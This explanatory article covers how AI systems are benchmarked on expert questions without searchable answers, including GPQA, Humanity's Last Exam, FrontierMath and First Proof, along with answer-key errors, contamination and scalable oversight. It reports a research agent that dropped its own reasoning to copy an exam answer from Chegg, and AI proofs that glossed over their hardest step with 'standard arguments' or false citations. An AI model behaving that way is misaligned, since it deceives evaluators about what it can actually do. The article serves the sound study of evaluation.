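# Evaluating AI systems on open-ended expert questions where the correct answer cannot be looked up

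## What counts as an expert question with no answer to look up

Researchers measure what an AI system can do by asking it questions and scoring its replies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the replies. Most benchmarks work like a school exam. For each question, the makers write down the answer or solution they consider correct, called the reference answer, and the system's reply is scored by comparing it with this answer. The reference answers together form the answer key.

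At the edge of a specialist field, the answer to a question may not appear in any public text, and only a few people (sometimes nobody) can tell whether a reply is right. Benchmark makers have still moved toward such questions, mainly because language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now get nearly everything on the older exams right.

### Answers that nobody can find, and answers that nobody can match

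The phrase "no answer to look up" conflates questions whose answers can't be found with questions whose answers can't be checked by matching them to a reference answer.

A search fails when the answer is unpublished, or when reaching it from published knowledge takes expert reasoning. Whether an answer can be matched to a reference answer depends on its form. A program can do this for a number, a formula or a letter, and questions with such answers are short-answer questions. A proof, a derivation, a diagnosis or a research plan is an open-ended answer, which can be right in many forms, so somebody or something has to judge it.

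A question can have either of these two properties without the other. Proofs of Pythagoras's theorem are easy to look up because hundreds have been published, but a new proof might resemble none of them and still be right. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects, has answers that are hard to find but easy to check a response against. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, required "non-searchable" questions and prohibited open-ended ones.

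If an AI system can find the answer to a question, the question no longer reliably measures whether the system can solve it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that current systems are so good at searching the literature, and at translating a question from one format into another, that an examiner struggles to tell solving from searching. The wider problem is contamination, which occurs when a test question, its answer or something very similar is in a model's training data or in what the model can find during the test. Protection against contamination is also temporary. The First Proof mathematicians kept their solutions encrypted until 13 February 2026 and then published them, so nobody can use those questions as a fresh test again. When there is no known answer to match a response against, the question can still measure ability, but grading is slow, expensive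 and open to dispute.

### Four kinds of question

Findability is a scale more than a switch, and four kinds of question sit at different points on it.

| Question | Why a search fails | Form of a right answer | Usual source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science question | The facts are public, but reaching the answer takes an expert's reasoning | One letter | A program with an answer key |
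| Numerical research-level question | The makers keep the problem and its answer private | One number or formula | A program with an answer key |
| Unpublished lemma | Its author has a proof and has not released it | Any valid proof or counterexample | Experts |
| Unsolved problem | Nobody has the answer | Any valid proof, disproof or construction | Experts or a computer check |

GPQA, a 2023 collection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has the words "Google-proof" in its full name. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that runs benchmarks, reproduces a sample question. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to choose which of four energy differences would let an experimenter tell them apart clearly. By the uncertainty principle, a short-lived state's energy is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant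 divided by its lifetime, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. Someone without a physics student's knowledge of this principle would hardly know what to search for.

Research-level questions with numerical answers are more difficult, but their answers are still easy to compare with the correct ones. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists mostly of private mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers or symbolic expressions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a problem in the hardest tier can take an expert weeks. Humanity's Last Exam has public questions of the same kind. In one, the solver must count the "natural cotransformations" (a term defined in the question) between two functors, which are maps between mathematical categories. The correct answer is a single number, whichever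 method the solver uses.

Abouzaid and colleagues drew most of First Proof's ten questions from lemmas, which are intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem, in their own unpublished work. Each has a proof of roughly five pages or less. One concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. If every point has a number, the squared differences along the edges add up to a total. A set of points is ε-light if, whatever the numbers, the edges inside the set contribute at most a fraction ε of that total. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph with n points has, for every ε between 0 and 1, an ε-light set of at least cεn points. The answer is "yes" or "no", so a random guess is right half the time. The question is worth setting because of the argument it requires, which no program can check by comparing it with the author's.

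An unsolved problem has no hidden solution. Until 2026, nobody knew whether infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model of that name, the best bound had been 246 for more than a decade before Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240, and the model then helped establish 186. Adamczewski and Bloom turned such problems into a benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 from a list of 652 open Erdős problems, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, for their interest and difficulty.

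### Where the verdict comes from

Every method of judging an answer relies on an expert at some stage. Methods differ in which stage that is, and so in what everyone else has to take on trust.

The cheapest way to grade a reply is to have a program compare it with a reference answer. For GPQA, Vals AI instructs the model to end with a set phrase that contains its choice, and a pattern-matching rule picks out the letter. The expert's work is finished before grading starts. Anyone who uses the score trusts that the reference answer is right, that no other answer is equally right, and that the model did not reach its answer by luck or bad reasoning. Guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Humanity's Last Exam encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model got it right through faulty reasoning, for instance by changing the number of answer choices.

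Expert judgment is the oldest grading method and still the usual one for proofs. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 mathematicians to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems, with at least two referees for each solution. This method depends on the referees' knowledge and patience, and AI-written proofs strain their patience. The referees repeatedly found solutions that explained the routine parts in meticulous detail but covered the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments", or with a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. A hurried reader could easily accept such a proof. Where a profession already has an established way of judging work, benchmark makers can use it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose official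 judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as those of human contestants.

Graders often score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that they judge separately. A rubric leaves graders less room to disagree, but anyone who relies on the score must also trust that the rubric includes the criteria that matter.

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other models. For Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3-mini only had to check answers against a reference answer, for example by matching a decimal to an equal fraction. A judge has more to assess when the answer is open-ended. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark on which it compared its models with Anthropic's Claude models. Anyone who relies on such scores is trusting that the judge can recognise a correct answer, does not give higher grades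 for fluent writing alone, and does not favour models from its own family.

The remaining method is to have a computer check a proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing proofs so that a small program can verify every step. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only solutions in Lean, so they need no referee and no hidden solution. They must still trust the small program and, more importantly, the translation of the problem into Lean. If the formal statement differs from what the mathematicians meant, even a flawless proof answers the wrong question. Some unsolved problems are simpler to check because a program can test a proposed solution directly against the problem's conditions. Epoch AI has built a separate benchmark from such problems.

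However the answers are judged, they seldom come from a model alone. The model usually runs inside a harness, which is software that can call it many times, give it tools and have its work checked before an answer is submitted. The choice of harness can change the score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reported 99.9% with its own harness, which changes two settings.

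### From exam questions to research problems

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, and since 2022 the field has largely moved from one saturated benchmark to the next. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes this turnover both to better models and to the likely presence of many test questions in training data. Leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that draws largely on practice papers for school, university and professional exams. On the 198-question Diamond subset of GPQA, its harder replacement, GPT-3.5 scored 31% and o1 73%. By September 2026 the top score was 95%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started lower still, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, partly because its makers had removed questions that models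 of the day could answer. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and in September 2026 OpenAI listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with the use of tools. FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated fastest. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. On the unsolved problems of FrontierMath Erdős, the same model scored 3%, or about two of the 68, with a budget of $300 for each. Questions that a specialist can answer in a few hours, with answers that a program can compare, now do little to separate the best models.

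### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

GPQA's creators intended it for more than scoring models. They hoped such difficult questions would help experts "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities", as quoted in *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks. This line of research is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

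In 2022 no system was broadly better than people, so researchers needed a stand-in for one. Bowman and colleagues took up a 2021 proposal by Cotra called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts check the results only at the end. If the non-experts succeed, and have good reason to believe they have, their method might also work on a future model that no expert can check.

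In a trial run, Bowman and colleagues used an answer key in place of experts. They gave participants MMLU questions, as well as five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words. People who could consult an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. But in each group of five, one person did far better without help than the other four, with 84% against 57% on the MMLU questions. The researchers excluded both people from the results because the design only makes sense with participants who lack the knowledge.

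That exclusion shows why answers that outsiders cannot find matter for oversight research as well as for scoring. If a participant already knows the answer or can look it up, researchers learn nothing about supervision. The experiment needs questions that experts can settle but an intelligent outsider with a search engine cannot. GPQA's Diamond subset fits this description closely because expert validators answered each question correctly, while at most one of three non-experts did.

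Models have since nearly caught up with the experts on that test. They match the answer key 95% of the time, so an expert has few errors left to catch. A question based on an unpublished lemma restores the gap for as long as the lemma's author stays ahead of the models. No expert knows the answer to an unsolved problem, which is the situation the oversight researchers were preparing for.

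## Collecting the questions and checking the answer key

The makers of such a test have to find people who know things that no textbook contains, get usable questions from them, and then make sure the reference answers are right, although hardly anyone is qualified to check them.

The steps are much the same for every question set. The makers recruit question writers and set rules for what they will accept. They test each draft question on people, AI models or both, and have another expert review the writer's solution. From the questions that survive, they choose a set with a reasonable balance of fields and difficulty. GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the second batch of First Proof roughly follow this outline, but their makers put most of their effort into different steps, which affects how far the answer keys can be trusted.

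### Recruiting authors

To collect the thousands of questions Humanity's Last Exam needed, its makers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. Each submission included a question, a short answer, a written explanation of the solution, and the contributor's name and affiliation.

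First Proof needed only ten problems and asked far more of each author. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted problems that require a nonstandard insight, with proofs of at most 8 pages that had never appeared in public. Each author had to write out the complete proof with accurate references and promise not to work or consult for an AI company between March and September 2026. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, one of the contributors, recalls a debate about whether to pay authors for such valuable data, given that mathematicians usually share problems for free.

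Each author also registered in advance a statement of what was new in the argument, how the proof went and how difficult the problem was. This prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that a problem must have been easy because a machine solved it. The difficulty estimates vary widely in form. Greene and McCoy estimated their lattice problem at four to five months of serious effort by two people. Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his published proof of a related conjecture could solve his problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Payne and Wang gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and the construction behind it, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying that construction correctly.

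The time people spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI systems could solve it. Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his geometry problem, and none of the four AI systems made substantial progress on it. One of the systems solved another problem that had taken three specialists four to five weeks.

### Testing drafts on people

Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions, and its makers had two groups of people try to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field chose the reference answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. It reports that skilled people from outside the field chose it 34% of the time, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes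 per question.

The makers needed both groups because a low score from outsiders alone might have meant that the questions were nonsense, and a high score from experts alone might have meant that anyone could answer them. The outsiders' 34% overstates how many answers they knew, because guessing earns 25%. If a person either knows the answer or picks at random, and *k* is the share of answers they know, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this estimate, the outsiders knew only 12% of the answers after half an hour of searching, while the experts knew 53%, or 65% using their adjusted score.

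The experts' misses are harder to interpret. When a physicist disagrees with the reference answer, the physicist may have made a mistake, the question may be ambiguous, or the reference answer may be wrong. The Diamond subset avoids most of this uncertainty because it includes a question only if both expert validators answered it correctly. A wrong reference answer will rarely pass that test, since two experts would have to repeat the question writer's mistake independently.

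However, the rule throws out sound questions that one of the two experts couldn't answer, which may include the hardest ones. It also makes the validators' accuracy on Diamond 100% by construction, so that figure can't serve as a human baseline.

### Testing drafts on models

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to test each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, and then to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

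The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, they gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help the author sharpen it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. But many questions were so specialised that the makers did not expect reviewers to verify the full solution. So the author, who stood to win a prize, may have been the only person who had properly checked the answer to some questions.

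First Proof's contributors also tested their draft problems on models. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could understand the problem at all, whether a standard approach would solve it, and whether the solution followed from a proof already in the literature. In the last week of April 2026, the authors gave their problems to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on high reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. This testing eliminated two candidate problems. A model immediately reduced one to a known result. For the other, a model searched and found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set.

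A single expert suggested by the author then refereed each human solution for correctness and clarity, and some authors revised their proofs in response. One person who reads the whole proof is a better safeguard than three who don't, but a referee suggested by the author is less independent than GPQA's validators were. The organisers chose the final ten for balance across fields, regions, and the authors' own estimates of difficulty and novelty.

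Whether a model solves a problem can also depend on the wording, so a problem may look harder than it is. According to Gilbert, the group prepared about 20 problems and called a problem "broken" if a model could solve it or came close. Contributors rephrased their problems to get the most out of the models, and one found that a model could solve his once he had worded it suitably.

A trial like this also goes out of date quickly. The models struggled with one step of Gilbert's own problem, which mixed probability and combinatorics. Over the next few months, OpenAI announced so many results in combinatorics that she expected models to solve that step too. Her problem went into a separate set for public experiments.

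### How a filter collects wrong answers

A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the reference answer is wrong. Filtering only for questions that models fail therefore keeps both kinds.

Suppose that question writers submit 1,000 drafts, 50 of which (5%) have wrong reference answers, and that a filter removes any question where a model's answer matches the reference. The models correctly answer 70% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 285. On a faulty question, a model that reasons correctly gives a different answer from the reference, so it is marked wrong and the question stays in the set. If a model happens to match one of the wrong answers, 49 faulty questions remain. The filtered set then has 334 questions, of which about 15% are faulty. The error rate has roughly tripled because the filter removed most of the sound questions but only one faulty question.

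In general, if a share *e* of the drafts is faulty and the models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is about *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)). This share rises as models improve. If 5% of the drafts are faulty and the models solve 90% of the sound ones, about 34% of the remaining questions are faulty. Makers therefore need a much lower share of faulty drafts when they want to stump strong models than when they only want to stump weak ones.

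Filtering by expert agreement has the opposite effect. Suppose two experts each match a sound reference answer 65% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 401 sound questions from the same 1,000 drafts pass the filter, along with an average of 0.5 faulty ones.

Removing questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, even when the filter is mild. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs benchmarks, started with 70 research-level physics questions from a test called CritPt v2. It removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, which left 40. A question with a wrong reference answer would almost never be among the 30. If two of the original 70 were faulty, both would almost certainly remain, and the faulty share would rise from 3% to 5%. The CritPt team had revised the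 questions, which is a sensible precaution in a set this small.

A question writer who wins a prize only if the models fail has reason to keep changing a question until they do, and an ambiguous question can make models fail as easily as a difficult one. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, blamed this incentive for the errors it found in Humanity's Last Exam. One question it criticized asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an element of which only five atoms have ever existed in a laboratory. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is a noble gas, and that published figures for terrestrial matter leave it out.

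### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse checked those answers using human review and AI analysis. It then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's makers also ran their own audits. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through the whole exam and repaired what they could.

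| Audit | Questions examined | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research directly contradicts the answer | About 29% |
| Makers, general | Two samples of 200, with a clean-up in between | Experts disagree with the answer, after discussion with organisers and author | 15.4% after the second round |
| Makers, targeted | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagree, after several reviews and a reply from the author | About 18% |
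| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts find a flaw in the question, answer or explanation | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided |

The best of the makers' three replies to FutureHouse is that a question needs several reviewers. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that showed the answer was right. When the makers counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected, the share of faulty questions in the targeted subset rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Further discussion had therefore cleared more than a quarter of the questions that had drawn an objection.

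The exam's makers also argued that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify from the literature. This is surely true of some questions, but people who use the test still can't tell an unpublished finding from a mistake. The makers also said that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the given options, whereas outside reviewers had looked for sources that prove the answer outright. That is a fair defence of those questions, but most of the exam is not multiple-choice.

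Even by the makers' own count, experts dispute 15.4% of the answers, or roughly one in six. That estimate comes from a sample of 200, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The makers kept correcting the exam after its first release. Scale AI offered bounties to people who reported major errors, and the makers announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba and its Qwen model team, had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation separately. They also had leading models attempt every question eight times and compared the results with the reference answers. When a question seemed fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and another group of experts chose between them or combined them. Many of the 1,143 revised questions had changes only to the explanation, which is not used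 in scoring, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

The scores in *HLE-Verified* allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and from 33% to 43% on all text-only questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the total, because a 38-point gain on 26% of the questions raises the overall score by 10 points. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published scores, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of the changes only cleaned up notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower, at least among the questions that Zhai and colleagues could settle.

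The same figures support the argument about filtering. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions but only about 40% on the rest. Grok 4.1 had a wider gap, with 43% against 24%. All seven models did better on the changed questions, though Gemini 3 Pro did so by only a point. We would expect this pattern if many of these questions had passed the filter because they were faulty rather than because they were especially hard.

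Another possible explanation is that the experts, who made the final decisions, drifted towards the answers that models tend to give, since model answers had helped to identify suspicious questions and models had suggested some of the repairs. Clearer wording also makes a question easier.

One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models. A draft model proposes the next word, and the target model accepts it with probability min(1, *P*ₜ/*P*_d), where *P*ₜ and *P*_d are the probabilities that the target and the draft assign to that word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original reference answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips run the two roles with slightly different arithmetic. That effect is real, but the question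 was about the algorithm. Any model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, which would have made the question more likely to enter the exam.

The share of answers found to be wrong differs by field. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers undecided. A low count of proven errors in those fields may therefore mean only that fewer people could check the answers.

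### The ceiling that wrong answers set

A perfect solver loses the mark on every question whose reference answer is wrong, so if a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, it scores 1 − *e*. With *e* at 15.4%, a perfect solver would score 84.6% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the sound questions, *m* its chance of matching a wrong reference answer, and *e* the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Its score is *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*. If *m* is close to zero, wrong reference answers shrink every score by the same factor. Two models that solve 90% and 100% of the sound questions would then score 76.1% and 84.6%, so a ten-point difference becomes 8.5 points. The 65% that OpenAI listed for Claude Fable 5.1 would correspond to about 77% of the sound questions. A model that scores clearly above 1 − *e* must be matching some of the wrong reference answers,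 perhaps because it shares the question writers' misconceptions or has seen the published key.

The ceiling matters little while models score 5%, but once they approach it, scores barely reflect further progress. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with it in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%.

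Given these scores, no more than about 22% of the reasoning answers in the new key can be wrong, unless the models often match wrong answers. That is a loose bound, and the bound for the knowledge half is even looser because the models score lower there. They may lack the knowledge, or that half may contain more wrong answers. Experts would have to check the questions that the best models miss to find out which.

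### Questions from research and questions written for a test

People wrote most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam to defeat models, whereas First Proof's problems came up in research that somebody was doing anyway. Writing questions to order makes it possible to collect thousands across many subjects, but those questions are not a sample of any wider body of work. A score of 40% on Humanity's Last Exam means that a model answered 40% of the questions left after the makers removed those that GPT-4o, o1 and a few other models could answer, not that it can do 40% of what a specialist does.

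DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, still scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1 on the full exam. This means the filter did not merely pick out quirks of the models used for filtering.

Problems from research have a clearer meaning because somebody needed the answer. They are also difficult in the way that real research is. Sarkar and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove that a certain space always has a particular property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. An examiner would be unlikely to invent that false start, but a system that does research often has to recover from false starts.

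First Proof is still far from a random sample of mathematics. Its organisers asked for short proofs from authors willing to hold back a result, and they dropped problems that looked too close to the literature. It has only ten problems, so each solution adds ten percentage points to a score.

Some of the First Proof problems were partly written for the test. Schwartz, for example, had already published a theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be relative to its width. He restated it for a different class of surfaces so that no system could just cite his paper. Three of the four systems still solved it, by adapting his published proof to the new surfaces.

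When a question comes from real research, its makers may also lack a complete reference answer. Milojević and Sudakov contributed a question about weighted sums of independent random variables, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the question asks for which *p* the sum is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. Their proof covers values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect the statement might hold up to 1/3, but they think proving that could be as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. One AI system proved the statement for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of values that appears to be new, but it missed the connection on which Milojević and Sudakov's proof depends. The referees had to decide how much credit to give this partial answer without a complete solution to compare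 it with.

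## Keeping the answers out of the model's reach

A correct answer key is useful only while models can't access it. Most ways of protecting the key make the test harder to reuse or harder for outsiders to check.

### How answers leak

Developers train models on text collected from the web, so a question published with its answer may end up in the next model's training data. People also copy questions between sites, and deleting the original file does not remove the copies.

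Question writers can leak their own questions by trying them on a chatbot. Before First Proof's first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues turned off the setting that lets companies train on their chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The mathematicians read the terms of service as allowing OpenAI to keep a chat for longer if it removed the link to the user, and Google to keep a chat for up to three years if its reviewers had read it.

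A developer may also have the test itself, perhaps because it paid for the test. Even without such a deal, the developer receives every private question that an evaluator sends to a model on its servers, but not the answer.

A model that can search the web may find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent, Tongyi Deep Research, came across the answer to a medical exam question on Chegg, a homework-help site, while working on the question. The agent dropped its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

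Even if nobody has published a question, the literature may contain something close to the answer, and an expert can only promise that they don't know of one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a model solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, didn't know about.

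### Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

The easiest defence is a canary string, a unique run of random characters that a test's makers put in every file. Developers can filter any document that contains it out of their training data, and a model that can complete the string has probably trained on the files. This only works if developers do the filtering, and it fails once somebody copies a question without the string.

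First Proof's first batch didn't rely on developers' cooperation. Its eleven mathematicians published ten questions, encrypted their solutions on 5 February 2026, and released the solutions on 13 February. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions using any AI system and full web access. Because the encrypted files were already online, the mathematicians couldn't change their answers after seeing what the models produced. However, each question could be used only once.

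Encryption protected the files, but some of the ideas were already public. Hairer's question asked whether a probability measure from quantum field theory keeps the same null sets (sets of probability zero) when a smooth function shifts it. A very short sketch of the proof had been on his homepage for some time, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a detailed proof. Kileel's question was a variant of a theorem he and two co-authors published in 2024. A model produced a better solution to Kolda's question than her own, and when she searched for its main idea, she found it in an earlier paper.

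Kileel's and Kolda's questions were also the two that models clearly answered correctly in the authors' trials. Contamination is a plausible explanation, but it has not been proven. The best answer to Kileel's question came from a model that had been told not to search the web, and it used a different argument from his.

Another drawback of the open format was that nobody could independently check whether the systems had received human help, as Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. OpenAI said that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, as judged by humans, and that its process was "not as clean as we would like".

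### Running the test in-house

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. They put each one on a fresh rented server, gave it the ten problems and allowed it 24 hours with no further input. The servers could reach the internet to call models and fetch some papers. Within ten days after the runs, First Proof published the problems, the solutions, the referee reports, the code and the logs.

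To publish all of that, Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems built on publicly available models. This ruled out Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released. The results therefore showed what a well-funded mathematician could use at the time, not what the leading companies could do.

The organisers also restricted authors to testing their drafts under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the exchange. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so nobody tested the drafts on it. No model in those trials had solved any of the final ten problems, but the four benchmarked systems, which included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and two harnesses built on it, together solved seven. Longer runs and the harnesses explain part of the difference, but the privacy rule also kept authors from finding out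 whether a stronger model could solve their problems.

First Proof writes new questions for every round, so leaks from earlier rounds don't compromise later ones, but this is slow. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each expert-graded round so far has needed about 30 referees. Other benchmarks get fresh questions with less work by extracting them from recent papers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists LemmaBench as one example, and RealMath uses only papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. The model can't have trained on those papers, but it could still find the answers by searching the web.

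New questions also make scores hard to compare between rounds. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in October, and the best, a harness called ProofCouncil, answered 9 of 10 problems correctly. In June an earlier version had solved 6. Much of the gain surely came from better models, but the problems were also different, the limit on the length of the human proofs had risen from 8 pages to 12, and wrong answers now earned negative marks.

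### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A private test avoids these costs because its makers can use the same questions for years. FrontierMath's contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and their instructions prohibited even emailing about the problems. Many of them believed that no AI company would see their work.

OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath. By the time Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, it had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. That day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

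Details of OpenAI's access to FrontierMath came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied with an apology. He said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. He added that a held-out set, which OpenAI hadn't seen, allowed independent checks. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had written that this set was still in development. Glazer believed the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

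Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then reported that OpenAI owned 300 commissioned problems and had access to all the statements and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it should have told them systematically.

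The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still see the statements of the 50 held-out problems, so the problems wouldn't test o3 on questions new to the company. He had a point, since anyone who has a problem's statement can pay a mathematician to solve it.

A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it builds 20 versions, all of which would solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and keeps the one that scores highest on 237 of them. The standard error of each score is at most √(0.25 × 0.75 / 237), or 2.8 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the mean. The chosen version would therefore score up to about 30% on average, although it is no better than the others. Several people who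 replied to the LessWrong post worried about this kind of use, which a promise not to train on the test doesn't cover.

Evaluators can use held-out problems to check whether an advantage comes from seeing the solutions, because such an advantage should disappear on them. By 2026 OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, and the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 in Tier 4.

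| Model and problem set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

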